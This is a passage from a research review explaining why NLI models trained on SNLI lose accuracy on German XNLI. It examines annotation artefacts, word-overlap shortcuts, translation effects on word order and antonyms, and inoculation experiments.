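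For the German study, this means that a model trained on MultiNLI has an advantage on XNLI unrelated to inference. It has already learned the habits of XNLI's writers, who came from the same pool of workers as MultiNLI's and followed the same prompts. A model trained on captions has not learned those habits, and the points it loses as a result count as transfer loss.

How well label clues in the hypotheses carry over to another corpus depends on the corpus. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), the paper that introduced ANLI, reports results for a RoBERTa model trained on ANLI's hypotheses without their premises. People wrote these hypotheses about Wikipedia passages. The model scored 51.9% on matched MultiNLI and 47.0% on SNLI. Its gain over chance was about two thirds of what RoBERTa-large gets from MultiNLI's own hypotheses, but only a third of what it gets from SNLI's. MultiNLI's clues, such as "never"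 and "some", seem to be common whenever people write this kind of sentence. SNLI's clues are mostly specific to SNLI, so learning them would probably help little on other corpora.

Two corpora built from the same premises can share some clues to the label and differ in others. Proebsting and Poliak had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write new hypotheses from SNLI's captions and instructions. A BERT classifier that read only these hypotheses got between 86% and 96% right, so the language models' hypotheses gave stronger clues than the crowd workers' did. Roughly a third of GPT-4's contradictions contain the word "swimming", regardless of what the photo shows. Classifiers trained on the machine-written hypotheses did much worse on the human ones, but a classifier trained on the human ones got 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on SNLI itself.

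### How a giveaway word causes errors elsewhere

Suppose two corpora consist of hypotheses about the same photos. In corpus A, people wrote "not" mainly when they needed a false sentence, while in corpus B they used it under every label. For the caption about two dogs running through a field, "The dogs are not outdoors" is a contradiction, "The dogs are not puppies" is neutral and "The dogs are not asleep" is an entailment.

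A model trained on A learns to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not". It judges all other pairs by comparing the sentences and gets 85% of them right.

| Per 1,000 pairs (all figures invented) | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses with "not" | 200 | 200 |
| Contradictions among them | 180 | 70 |
| Neutral or entailed among them | 20 | 130 |
| Correct answers on hypotheses with "not" | 180 | 70 |
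| Correct answers on the other 800 | 680 | 680 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 75% |

The model's accuracy drops 11 points from corpus A to corpus B, although both have the same topics and types of contradiction. A model trained on B would learn that "not" predicts little and would also compare the sentences in pairs containing "not". It would score about 85% on B, so the transfer loss is 10 points. Adding captions on new subjects to A wouldn't reduce that loss as long as people kept using "not" in the same way.

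More generally, let s be the share of hypotheses in the new corpus that contain the word, a the accuracy of a model that compares the sentences, and q the share of those hypotheses that really are contradictions. A model that always follows the word loses

s × (a − q),

which here is 0.2 × (0.85 − 0.35) = 0.10.

A model that associates negation words with contradiction could lose several points of accuracy on MultiNLI. About 31% of MultiNLI's pairs contain a negation word, and 48% of those are contradictions. BERT trained on MultiNLI gets 84% right overall. A model that answered "contradiction" on every pair with a negation word would lose 0.31 × (0.84 − 0.48), or about 11 points. That is more than BERT's transfer loss of 8.5 points from SNLI to MultiNLI, so BERT can't be applying the rule to every such pair. But the 31% includes pairs with negation only in the premise, and a negation word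 could make a model more likely to answer "contradiction" without making it always do so. The shortcut could then explain most of the 8.5 points or hardly any.

Other giveaways lower accuracy because they are missing from the new text. "Cat" and "outdoors" rarely appear in government reports, so a model that relies on them loses the help they gave it on captions, though they don't mislead it.

Missing coverage makes a model overlook contradictions, but shortcuts cause different errors. A model that has learned to associate "not" with contradiction should report contradictions that aren't there, as should a model trained under SNLI's rule that both sentences describe the same event.

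Researchers can test whether a model relies on a shortcut or on a rule about events by editing the sentence. Replacing "The dogs are not asleep" with "The dogs are awake" keeps the label the same, so if the model's answer changes, the wording must be the cause. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated this kind of edit for BERT and RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI. One language model proposed surface patterns, statistical tests kept those associated with a label, and a second language model rewrote sentence pairs to remove the pattern without changing the label. One such pattern is the word "never", which raises the odds of contradiction in MultiNLI by a factor of 2.9.

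BERT's confidence in the expected label fell for nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa's fell for six. RoBERTa was unaffected by the contradiction patterns that BERT relied on, which may partly explain why it loses less accuracy than BERT when moved from SNLI to MultiNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava trained on MultiNLI, though, and a model may learn different patterns from SNLI's captions. Running an SNLI-trained model on XNLI pairs edited in the same way would be the most direct test of whether artefacts caused the German result.

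### Changing one word

Glockner and colleagues built a challenge set for word knowledge by making one-word replacements in premises from SNLI's training set. In one pair, a man holding a saxophone becomes a man holding an electric guitar. Every new word already occurred in SNLI's training data. After crowd workers checked the results, 8,193 pairs remained. The researchers estimated human accuracy on these pairs at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's test set.

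| Model | SNLI test set | New pairs | New pairs after adding MultiNLI to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | 65.8% |
| Residual encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | 68.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 74.9% |
| KIM (ESIM plus WordNet) | 88.6% | 83.5% | not tested |
| WordNet lookup alone | not tested | 85.8% | not tested |

The three ordinary models scored between 22 and 33 points lower on the new pairs than on SNLI's, although people find the new pairs easier. Even these scores overstate the models' ability, because 7,164 of the new pairs are contradictions and a program that always answered "contradiction" would get 87%.

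The models failed on some kinds of contradiction far more than on others:

| Replaced word | Example | Decomposable Attention | Residual encoder | ESIM | KIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal numbers | fifth / 16th | 2.1% | 5.4% | 21.0% | 56.6% |
| Countries | Mexico / Peru | 15.2% | 66.2% | 25.4% | 70.8% |
| Nationalities | Greek / Italian | 37.5% | 70.9% | 35.9% | 73.5% |
| Antonyms | loves / dislikes | 41.6% | 58.2% | 70.4% | 86.5% |
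| Cardinal numbers | five / seven | 53.5% | 53.1% | 75.5% | 93.4% |
| Colours | red / blue | 85.0% | 87.0% | 96.1% | 98.3% |
| Synonyms (entailment) | happy / joyful | 97.5% | 86.1% | 99.7% | 92.1% |

The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks. Glockner and colleagues suspect that the models answered "entailment" because the two sentences share every word but one, without recognising the synonyms.

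The failures cluster in numbers and places, which SNLI's captions seldom contrast. They are the best evidence for the claim by Pucknat and colleagues that SNLI covers too few contradiction types. Adding MultiNLI's training pairs recovered 6 to 14 points, but Glockner and colleagues credit the improvement to nearly doubling the data, so variety may not be the reason. Adding SciTail, a much smaller corpus of school science, changed the scores by three points or less in either direction.

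The test can't show how much these gaps lower accuracy on XNLI, because nobody knows how many of XNLI's contradictions depend on a single word of this kind. As a rough guide, if one in ten did, a model that missed them all would lose about 3.3 points of accuracy, since contradictions make up a third of the test set.

Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, used test pairs even closer to the training data. They took pairs that the models had trained on and swapped two related words between premise and hypothesis. In one pair, a soccer game takes place at sunset and a basketball game at sunrise, and swapping "sunset" and "sunrise" leaves the pair a contradiction. The swaps barely affected ESIM and Decomposable Attention, which still got 93.3% and 94.6% of the antonym pairs right.

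Most of that success came from remembering word pairs. In 40 of the swapped pairs, the two words never occurred in that order in SNLI's training data, such as "sunrise" in the premise and "sunset" in the hypothesis. On these, ESIM scored 60%, Decomposable Attention 50%, and a simpler network 40%. Decomposable Attention answered "contradiction", the correct label in every case, for 98.5% of the swapped pairs whose words usually went with that label in training, 81% of those whose words usually went with "neutral", and 50% of those whose word pair it hadn't seen.

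The models did better on hypernyms, words for a broader category, such as "bridge" for "footbridge". On hypernym pairs in an unseen order they scored 69%, 78% and 56%, slightly better than on all the swapped hypernym pairs together. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues suggest that the pretrained word vectors hold information about categories, but that opposites are harder to infer from them. This matches what Glockner and colleagues found with "fifth" and "sixteenth".

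With only forty pairs, a score of 60% is uncertain by about 15 points either way. The gap between that score and the 93% on all antonym pairs is much too large to be chance, but ESIM's nine-point gap between unseen antonyms and unseen hypernyms could be due to chance.

Another of their experiments showed that a small edit to a familiar sentence often failed to change ESIM's answer, even when it changed the correct label. In one pair, the premise described an old woman, and they changed "young" to "aged" in the hypothesis so that the two sentences no longer conflicted. On the pairs whose label had changed, ESIM got only 55% right, and 100 of its 131 errors repeated the label of the original pair.

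### Taking shared words for entailment

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS, the best-known challenge set for the task, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models treat a hypothesis as entailed if all its words occur in the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" but the wrong one when it is "The actor was paid by the judge".

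"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) tests whether models follow any of three versions of a word-overlap rule. The lexical overlap version accepts any hypothesis made from the premise's words. The subsequence version accepts any unbroken stretch of the premise, so it wrongly predicts that "The managers near the scientist resigned" entails "The scientist resigned". The constituent version accepts any complete grammatical part of the premise, so it wrongly predicts that "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" entails "The actor slept". The test set has ten sentence templates for each version, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs generated from each template.

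HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including SPINN, the tree-based network that Pucknat and colleagues apparently also used.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed pairs | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
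| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models answered "entailment" nearly every time. BERT averaged about 55% over the six kinds of pair, but that average hides how lopsided its answers were. It got every pair wrong in which the subject and object had simply swapped places.

McCoy and colleagues think the training data is mostly to blame, because other researchers had found that BERT can tell subjects from objects. MultiNLI's training set contains 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. Half of those 261 have a negation in the premise, so a model could learn to classify them by the negation and still keep the rule. People didn't rely on the rule, as crowd workers scored 76% on a sample, with similar accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs, and three linguists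 scored 97%.

A model can also learn from SNLI to predict entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise does so for 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses but only 0.2% of the others, which means about 16,000 pairs support this rule and some 700 contradict it.

The shortcut that HANS tests, predicting entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, explains little of the accuracy lost on XNLI. In MultiNLI, 261 training pairs, or 0.07%, break this rule. If the same share holds in XNLI, about three of its 5,000 test pairs per language break it, and a model that got all of them wrong would lose less than a tenth of a point. A looser version of the shortcut, in which a large but incomplete overlap pushes the model towards entailment, could lower accuracy more. The effect on German contradiction detection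 would be smaller, because its two-way score ignores confusions between entailment and neutral.

Models can learn to pass HANS. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to MultiNLI, and BERT then got nearly every HANS pair right, although it had seen the templates in training. Ravuru and Srivastava raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points by retraining against the shortcuts their method found.

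### Shortcuts in current models

There are few recent results on these challenge sets, and some are easy to misread. Boglioni and colleagues trained OPT and OLMo 2 models on only 32 SNLI pairs, and the models scored between 50% and 57% on HANS. Most of them had hardly learned SNLI either, scoring between 53% and 76% where guessing gets 50%, so their low HANS scores are not clear evidence of the failure seen in older models. The exception was an OPT model with 13 billion parameters, which scored 82.9% on SNLI, 71.9% on MultiNLI and 57.1% on HANS. Like BERT, it did well on ordinary pairs and poorly on pairs whose two sentences share their words.

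*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar tendency in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model that was not trained on SNLI for the test. The model did best on the metaphor corpora in which premise and hypothesis share the most wording. This is weak evidence for a shortcut, because the corpora may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

The most informative recent test is the one in which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted words from the pairs. Without its nouns, "The dogs are not sitting on a couch" becomes "The are not sitting on a", and a reader can't tell what it is about. They measured how much of its score above chance a model keeps:

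R = 100 × (s − c) / (s₀ − c),

where s₀ is the accuracy on intact text, s the accuracy on the damaged text and c the chance level. For most models they first corrected for a tendency to favour one answer, which the damage makes worse.

| Model | R without nouns, MultiNLI | R without nouns, ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
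| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |

RoBERTa's 72% corresponds to labelling about 73% of MultiNLI's pairs correctly with every noun missing. The language models, which had no fine-tuning on the task, kept less than RoBERTa. They kept far more on MultiNLI than on ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool a model. Grok 4.7 is the exception, though its sample was small.

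In some of these pairs, the remaining words could still legitimately give the answer, since "running" and "sitting" conflict whoever is doing them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore tested new pairs they had built, some in MultiNLI's style and some without the known giveaways. With nouns deleted, all eight language models kept more of their score on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the others. With function words deleted instead, a class that includes many of the giveaways, the models kept more of their score on the pairs without giveaways. The models therefore rely partly on the giveaways, even though they were never trained on SNLI or MultiNLI for the test.

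Current models can evidently use these clues, but they don't depend on them alone. Qwen3.8-27B labelled 75.2% of ANLI's unaltered pairs correctly and GPT-4o 71.4%, while the RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses got between 42% and 51%, depending on the round.

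## Experiments that separate language and translation from content

Nearly all of these tests for shortcuts and missing types used English text. The German study used translated text, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the language or the translation rather than the content of the sentences.

### Four scores that would answer the question

XNLI suits this question because its English and German parts contain the same pairs with the same labels. Take a model fine-tuned on English SNLI, and let S be its accuracy on SNLI's own test set, E its accuracy on English XNLI and G its accuracy on German XNLI. The drop from SNLI to German XNLI is then

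S − G = (S − E) + (E − G).

S − E is the drop in score caused by moving to a new corpus, with its other genres, writers and difficulty, while the language stays English. E − G is the drop caused by German and by translation, while the content stays the same. Measuring E and G for a model fine-tuned on MultiNLI would show whether every model has the same E − G drop or whether the drop is larger after training on captions.

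The MultiNLI half of this comparison exists. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, list these three-way scores for the large XLM-RoBERTa:

| Fine-tuning data | English XNLI (E) | German XNLI (G) | E − G |
|---|---|---|---|
| English MultiNLI | 88.8% | 82.7% | 6.1 |
| MultiNLI machine-translated into all of XNLI's languages | 88.7% | 84.6% | 4.1 |
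| English SNLI | no published score | no published score | unknown |

Results for the SNLI half of the comparison seem to be missing from the literature, but a related model gives a rough idea of the English score. RoBERTa-large got 85.0% on matched MultiNLI after Dutt and colleagues trained it on SNLI, and it gets 91.3% on English XNLI after training on MultiNLI. The two test sets were built the same way, so training on SNLI's captions instead of MultiNLI lowers this model's English accuracy by about six points. XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy drops by about the same amount from English to German.

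*Learning Cross-Lingual Sentence Representations via a Multi-task Dual-Encoder Model* (Chidambaram, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reports the closest thing to a full set of scores. Its small network learned to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, and learned inference from English SNLI and MultiNLI together. It scored about 84% on English SNLI, about 74% on SNLI pairs that people had translated into French or Spanish, and about 65% on French, Spanish and German XNLI. For French and Spanish, accuracy therefore fell about ten points with the change of language and about nine more with the change of corpus.

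The translated SNLI pairs came from *Baselines and test data for cross-lingual inference* (2017), whose translators checked that each label still held. The pairs cover Arabic, French, Russian and Spanish but not German, so repeating the calculation for German would require new translations. The ten-point loss is also a poor guide to XLM-RoBERTa, which loses only about five points between English and French or Spanish on XNLI. Because the training data included MultiNLI, the nine points understate the loss for a model trained only on captions.

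### How translation changes the words two sentences share

XNLI's translators translated each premise and hypothesis separately, so translated pairs should share fewer words than the English ones. Models that use shared words as a sign of entailment, as BERT did on HANS, should then predict "entailment" too rarely.

Artetxe and colleagues found that XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned on English MultiNLI, predicted "entailment" for 32.4% of XNLI's English development pairs, close to the true share of a third, but for only 27.0% of the pairs in the other 14 languages. The share of "neutral" predictions rose from 33.2% to 37.8%, while "contradiction" rose only slightly, from 34.4% to 35.2%.

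They tried to correct for this by fine-tuning on text that had also been translated. One version of MultiNLI was translated into Finnish or Spanish and back into English, and another was left in Finnish or Spanish. Each version had the same number of pairs as the original, so extra data could not explain any gain. Fine-tuning on the Finnish version raised XLM-RoBERTa's average over XNLI's 15 languages from 81.0% to 83.4%, although Finnish isn't one of them. The German score rose from 84.3% to 86.5%.

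They also adjusted the classifier's preference for each label until it predicted the labels in their true proportions. This raised average accuracy by 1.4 points for the model trained on English but by only 0.4 for the model trained on Finnish, because translated training data had already removed most of the imbalance. With both corrections, average test accuracy was 2.8 points higher than the best earlier result for this kind of transfer. For systems that translate the test pairs into English first, the gain was 4.3 points. In German, the two corrections raised XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy from 82.7% to 84.8%, closing about a third of its gap to English.

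We can't tell from XNLI alone whether the rest of the gap comes from the language or from translation, because only its English text is original and the rest is translated. Artetxe and colleagues therefore had native speakers write 2,490 new pairs in Spanish and had professionals translate them into English. XLM-RoBERTa scored higher on the Spanish originals (81.0%) than on the English translations (77.5%), although it was fine-tuned on English MultiNLI.

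We can use these scores to estimate the two costs. Suppose that reading Spanish costs the model L points, that reading translated text costs it T points, and that the two costs add up. On XNLI's development pairs it scored 90.5% in English and 85.5% in Spanish, so

L + T = 5.0.

On the new pairs, the Spanish text is original and the English is translated, so

T − L = 81.0 − 77.5 = 3.5.

This gives T ≈ 4.3 and L ≈ 0.8, so translation accounts for about 85% of the Spanish gap on XNLI. The estimate assumes that translating into English lowers accuracy as much as translating into Spanish. German itself may lower XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy a little more than Spanish does, but translation probably also causes most of the six-point drop on German XNLI for a model of this kind.

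The correction helped only on translated text. On the Spanish originals, the model fine-tuned on Finnish scored 81.1%, and the one fine-tuned on English scored 81.0%. Training on translated data evidently improves a model's performance on translated tests without improving its Spanish.

Translation can also change the correct label. *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* (2024) had native speakers relabel 200 of XNLI's pairs in each of three languages. Their labels matched the official ones for 90.5% of the English pairs, 66.5% of the Hindi pairs and 60% of the Urdu pairs. With machine translations of the same English text in place of the professional ones, agreement rose to 80% for Hindi and 71% for Urdu. No such count seems to exist for German, but the effect there must be much smaller, since XLM-RoBERTa's answers match 84.8% of the German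 labels.

### Which contradictions survive translation

Two groups found that machine-translated training data makes models worse at antonyms and numbers, which are two of the seven contradiction types in the 2008 scheme. Artetxe and colleagues tested XLM-RoBERTa on English challenge sets, and the model fine-tuned on Finnish translations behaved quite differently from the one fine-tuned on the English originals:

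| Challenge set | Fine-tuned on English originals | Fine-tuned on Finnish translations |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 78.4% | 64.3% |
| Reasoning about numbers | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| Misleading word overlap | 67.3% | 77.8% |
| Misleading negation words | 61.2% | 68.5% |

The translated data weakened the shortcuts, which explains the gains in the last two rows, but it also weakened knowledge of antonyms. A model fine-tuned on MultiNLI translated into Finnish and back into English scored only 60.6% on antonyms, so the switch to Finnish doesn't explain that loss.

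Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models*, found the same in Chinese. They made contradictions by replacing a noun or adjective in a Chinese sentence with its antonym. XLM-RoBERTa got 65.8% of these pairs right after fine-tuning on English MultiNLI, but 55.5% after fine-tuning on a Chinese machine translation of the same data. Fine-tuning on four English corpora, about 1.3 million pairs in total, raised the score to 80.4%. Adding the Chinese translations to those corpora lowered it to 66.2%.

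A likely reason is that translation software doesn't reliably turn opposites into opposites. If "big" and "small" become words that don't clearly conflict, the sentence pair is still labeled "contradiction" but no longer helps the model learn what makes it one. Neither group tested this explanation.

Negation seems to travel better. K and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller XLM-RoBERTa on English MultiNLI, then compared its accuracy on English pairs with its accuracy on machine translations of them into nine languages, not including German. Each figure below is the average loss in points for pairs that need a certain kind of reasoning:

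| Kind of reasoning | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 18.4 | 8.1 |
| Cause and effect | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Outside knowledge | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| "And" and "or" | 19.7 | 11.3 |
| Word meaning | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Sentence structure | 18.2 | 12.7 |

XLM-RoBERTa's larger pretraining cut the loss on negation by more than half but hardly changed the loss on outside knowledge. K and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model which words correspond to "not" and "never" in other languages. Negation transferred badly to Swahili, which fits this idea because Swahili marks negation inside the verb. For example, "I am not singing" is the single word *siimbi*.

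These losses include the effect of machine translation errors. Native speakers judged 38% of a sample of the Spanish pairs to be partly garbled. Of the Swahili pairs, they judged 40% to be partly garbled and another 37% to make no sense at all. The differences between kinds of reasoning are also only a few points for XLM-RoBERTa.

Even so, the results suggest a way to tell whether translation or coverage caused the German failure. SNLI's contradictions contain many antonyms and little negation, so a model should miss mainly contradictions that use negation if the cause is poor coverage, and mainly those that use antonyms if the cause is bad translation. The error list that the German group published in 2022 includes both kinds of error but gives no counts, so it doesn't favour either explanation.

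### What translated German leaves out

In German, the endings of articles and some nouns show who does what, so a sentence can start with its object. *Der Arzt warnt den Kunden* and *Den Kunden warnt der Arzt* both mean that the doctor warns the client. English rarely allows this order, and text translated from English rarely uses it.

For *Can current NLI systems handle German word order*, Ines Reinig and Katja Markert built a challenge set called WOGLI. Each of its 16,971 premises is a short sentence such as "The doctor warns the client", paired with two hypotheses. One swaps the roles and keeps the subject first ("The client warns the doctor"), so it doesn't follow from the premise. The other keeps the meaning but puts the object first, so it does follow. The three sentences differ only in word order and word endings, and every verb and noun is common in the training data.

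Reinig and Markert fine-tuned three models on the German machine translation of MultiNLI that comes with XNLI. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on WOGLI.

| Model | German XNLI | WOGLI | Roles swapped (not entailed) | Object first (entailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German BERT, base size | 76.7% | 50.2% | 0.3% | 100% |
| Multilingual BERT | 75.2% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| GBERT-large | 84.7% | 57.7% | 27.4% | 87.9% |

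The two smaller models answered "entailment" nearly every time. GBERT-large did somewhat better, and did best when the case endings were easiest to see. It got 33% of the swapped pairs right when the new subject was a masculine noun, whose article changes between *der* and *den*, and 22% when it was a feminine noun, whose article is *die* as both subject and object.

Reinig and Markert blame the translated training data. They took 38,090 short German clauses with a subject and an object from its hypotheses and found that only 1.8% start with the object, compared with about 14% in ordinary German. Most of that 1.8% start with *das* ("this"). The translation also has too many masculine job titles, because the software usually translates "doctor" as *Arzt* and seldom as the feminine *Ärztin*.

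The missing word order can't be the whole explanation, though. The models failed on hypotheses with the subject first, the usual order in the training data, and got the unusual order right only because they labelled everything an entailment. English BERT made the same mistake on HANS. So WOGLI's main result is that the word-overlap shortcut persists after translation into German.

A harder version of the test isolates word order better. Its hypotheses start with the object and also swap the roles, as in *Den Arzt warnt der Kunde*, so neither the shared words nor the unusual order gives the right answer. GBERT-large got 0.2% of these right. Reinig and Markert then retrained it with 2,074 WOGLI pairs added to the 392,702 translated ones. It got nearly 100% on the rest of WOGLI but only 23% on the harder version, probably because it had learned from the extra pairs that an object at the start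 means entailment.

The extra pairs raised the model's accuracy on this kind of German sentence from 58% to nearly 100% but left its score on German XNLI unchanged at 84.7%. XNLI's German test sentences are translations too, so a model with a weakness in word order would lose accuracy on German reviews and annual reports with hardly any change in its XNLI score.

### Comparing native and translated training data

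Hu and colleagues also compared translated data with pairs that people wrote in Chinese from the start. OCNLI has 50,000 such training pairs, and its writers followed the MultiNLI procedure. XLM-RoBERTa scored as follows on OCNLI's development pairs:

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on OCNLI |
|---|---|
| English MultiNLI (390,000 pairs) | 72.0% |
| Chinese machine translation of MultiNLI (390,000) | 72.6% |
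| Native Chinese OCNLI (50,000) | 79.2% |
| OCNLI and the machine translation | 80.3% |
| Four English corpora (1.3 million) | 73.7% |
| OCNLI and the four English corpora | 82.2% |

Training on English MultiNLI and on its Chinese translation gave almost the same score on OCNLI, so training in the test language made little difference. OCNLI's native Chinese training pairs, an eighth as many, gave a score about seven points higher. But those pairs also share their sources, writers and label habits with the test pairs, so the gap can't be attributed to translation alone. Even without translation, BERT lost 8.5 points when trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI.

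Native data may also help because it contains phrases that no translation would produce. On a small set of four-character Chinese idioms, though, XLM-RoBERTa did best (74%) after training on the four English corpora, compared with 70% after training on the native OCNLI data alone and 62% after training on the machine translation. Since the idioms hardly occur in English inference data, the model must have learned them during pretraining, and the machine-translated pairs seem to have interfered with that knowledge.

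*Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (Keinan and Tsarfaty, 2026) compares native and translated Hebrew data, in both directions. Because all earlier Hebrew NLI data came from English, Keinan and Tsarfaty built HEntailment, a corpus of 173,460 pairs, from Hebrew datasets made for other tasks. Most of the entailed hypotheses come from question-answer pairs, summaries and paraphrases. For contradictions, they used rules to change a name, a number or an adjective in an entailed hypothesis, then used a language model to filter out the failures. For neutral pairs, they took the hypothesis from a different document on a similar topic.

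Six language models were tested on HEntailment before and after fine-tuning on 15,000 pairs from HebNLI, a Hebrew translation of MultiNLI. The three models that were weakest before fine-tuning gained between 1 and 19 points in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The three that were strongest, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B, lost between 26 and 29 points.

The losses were mostly on neutral pairs. The three strong models called 2% to 3% of the neutral pairs contradictions before fine-tuning and 59% to 75% afterwards. Their ability to tell entailment from contradiction fell by only 2 to 11 points.

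Translation is unlikely to have caused such a lopsided change. HEntailment's neutral hypotheses come from other documents, so they usually describe other events, whereas MultiNLI's prompts ask for a sentence about the same situation as the premise. A model that has learned to treat both sentences as describing the same event will label any two similar reports with different details as contradictions. Keinan and Tsarfaty suggest that fine-tuning moved the boundary between neutral and contradiction, but they didn't test this.

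Other results from the study also suggest that how people made a corpus matters at least as much as whether they wrote it in Hebrew or translated it from English. LCHAIM, like HebNLI, is a Hebrew corpus translated from English, but from a different source. Training on HebNLI raised the six models' scores by 20 points on HebNLI but only 7 on LCHAIM, and training on LCHAIM lowered their HebNLI scores by 3 points. Training on the questions or paraphrases in HEntailment, a native Hebrew corpus, raised the HebNLI scores by 6 to 8 points, while training on one of its two sets of summaries lowered them by 11.

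### How much of the German result this explains

The German study trained and tested only on German pairs, so a model's general weakness in German lowers both scores and has little effect on the drop between them. The weakness matters only in comparisons with English scores, such as the estimate that XLM-RoBERTa would get about 96% on English SNLI with two labels, nearly ten points above its reported 86.5% on German XNLI. With three labels and translated training data, the large XLM-RoBERTa scores 4.1 points lower on German XNLI than on English XNLI. Merging entailment and neutral removes roughly 40% to 60% of such errors, so weakness in German would account for about two of the ten points.

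Even that may be too high, because the errors that Artetxe and colleagues traced to translation mostly confuse entailment with neutral, a distinction that a two-way score ignores. The German group also trained on translated text, much as Artetxe and colleagues did to correct the problem. One used translations of MultiNLI and the other translations of captions, so the corrections aren't identical, but little is left in the group's two-way score for shared words to explain.

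The damage to antonyms and numbers is harder to dismiss, because it makes a model miss contradictions, and those errors count in full. The translated SNLI test can hide this damage if the software garbled antonyms the same way in the training and test pairs. XNLI's human translators probably kept antonyms intact, so a model could do well on machine-translated captions and fail on properly translated opposites. Fine-tuning one copy of XLM-RoBERTa on 100,000 English SNLI pairs and another on DeepL's German translations of the same pairs, then testing both on German XNLI, would measure this effect.

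Most of the drop must therefore come from the move to a new corpus, whose genres, contradiction types, difficulty and labeling habits all differ from SNLI's. The Hebrew results are a reason to look at labeling habits first. There, a change in the boundary models use between neutral and contradiction lowered strong models' scores far more than translation lowers XLM-RoBERTa's on XNLI. A two-way score also counts every neutral pair that a model labels a contradiction as an error.

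## Experiments that change the training data

The most direct test of the German group's explanation is to add the topics and contradiction types that SNLI lacks to the training data, keep the model and test set fixed, and see whether the scores rise. But new pairs rarely differ from the old ones in only one way. They may also be harder, more numerous, or written by people with different labeling habits, and any of these differences can change the score by itself.

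### Inoculating a model with a few examples

The cheapest version of the test needs only a few hundred new pairs. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, started with models that failed on a challenge set and continued their training on a small sample of it. They then tested each model on the rest of the challenge set and on its original test data. They distinguish three outcomes:

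- The model now does well on both. The original training data lacked something that the model could easily learn.
- Neither score changes. The weakness lies in the model, which can't learn the pattern even when it sees examples.
- The score on the original test data falls. The two sets conflict in some way, for example because a word goes with one label in the first set and another label in the second.

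They ran this on ESIM and Decomposable Attention models trained on MultiNLI, using five "stress tests" that other researchers had made by altering MultiNLI pairs or generating new ones.

| Stress test | What is unusual about the pairs | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" at the end of the hypothesis | challenge score recovers |
| Negation | "and false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis | challenge score recovers |
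| Spelling errors | misspelled words | little change |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times at the end of the premise | little change |
| Numerical reasoning | quantities to compare or add up | challenge score recovers, original score falls |

ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training set, to close over 90% of the gap on word overlap and on negation. The coverage explanation predicts this result. But the model only had to learn to ignore a meaningless phrase, and real negation takes many forms that change the label.

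A model can recover on a test without learning the skill it is meant to measure. ESIM closed the whole gap on the numerical test after training on 100 examples, too few to learn arithmetic. Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that three simple rules score above 80% on this test. About 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. The models probably learned rules of this kind, which would also explain why they got worse on ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

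Later models can lose accuracy in the same way. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence* (2021) reports on a large RoBERTa model that judges statements about tables. After inoculation with 100 to 300 altered examples, the model did better on the altered pairs and worse on the original test sets.

The method would suit the German result well. A researcher could take XLM-RoBERTa trained on translated captions, train it further on a few hundred of XNLI's German development pairs, and test it on both corpora. If the XNLI score rose and the SNLI score held steady, the captions lacked something easy to learn. If the SNLI score fell, the two corpora probably label similar sentences differently. A higher XNLI score would still not show what the captions lacked, because even a small sample of XNLI reflects its writers' habits as well as its topics.

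### Generating the missing sentence patterns

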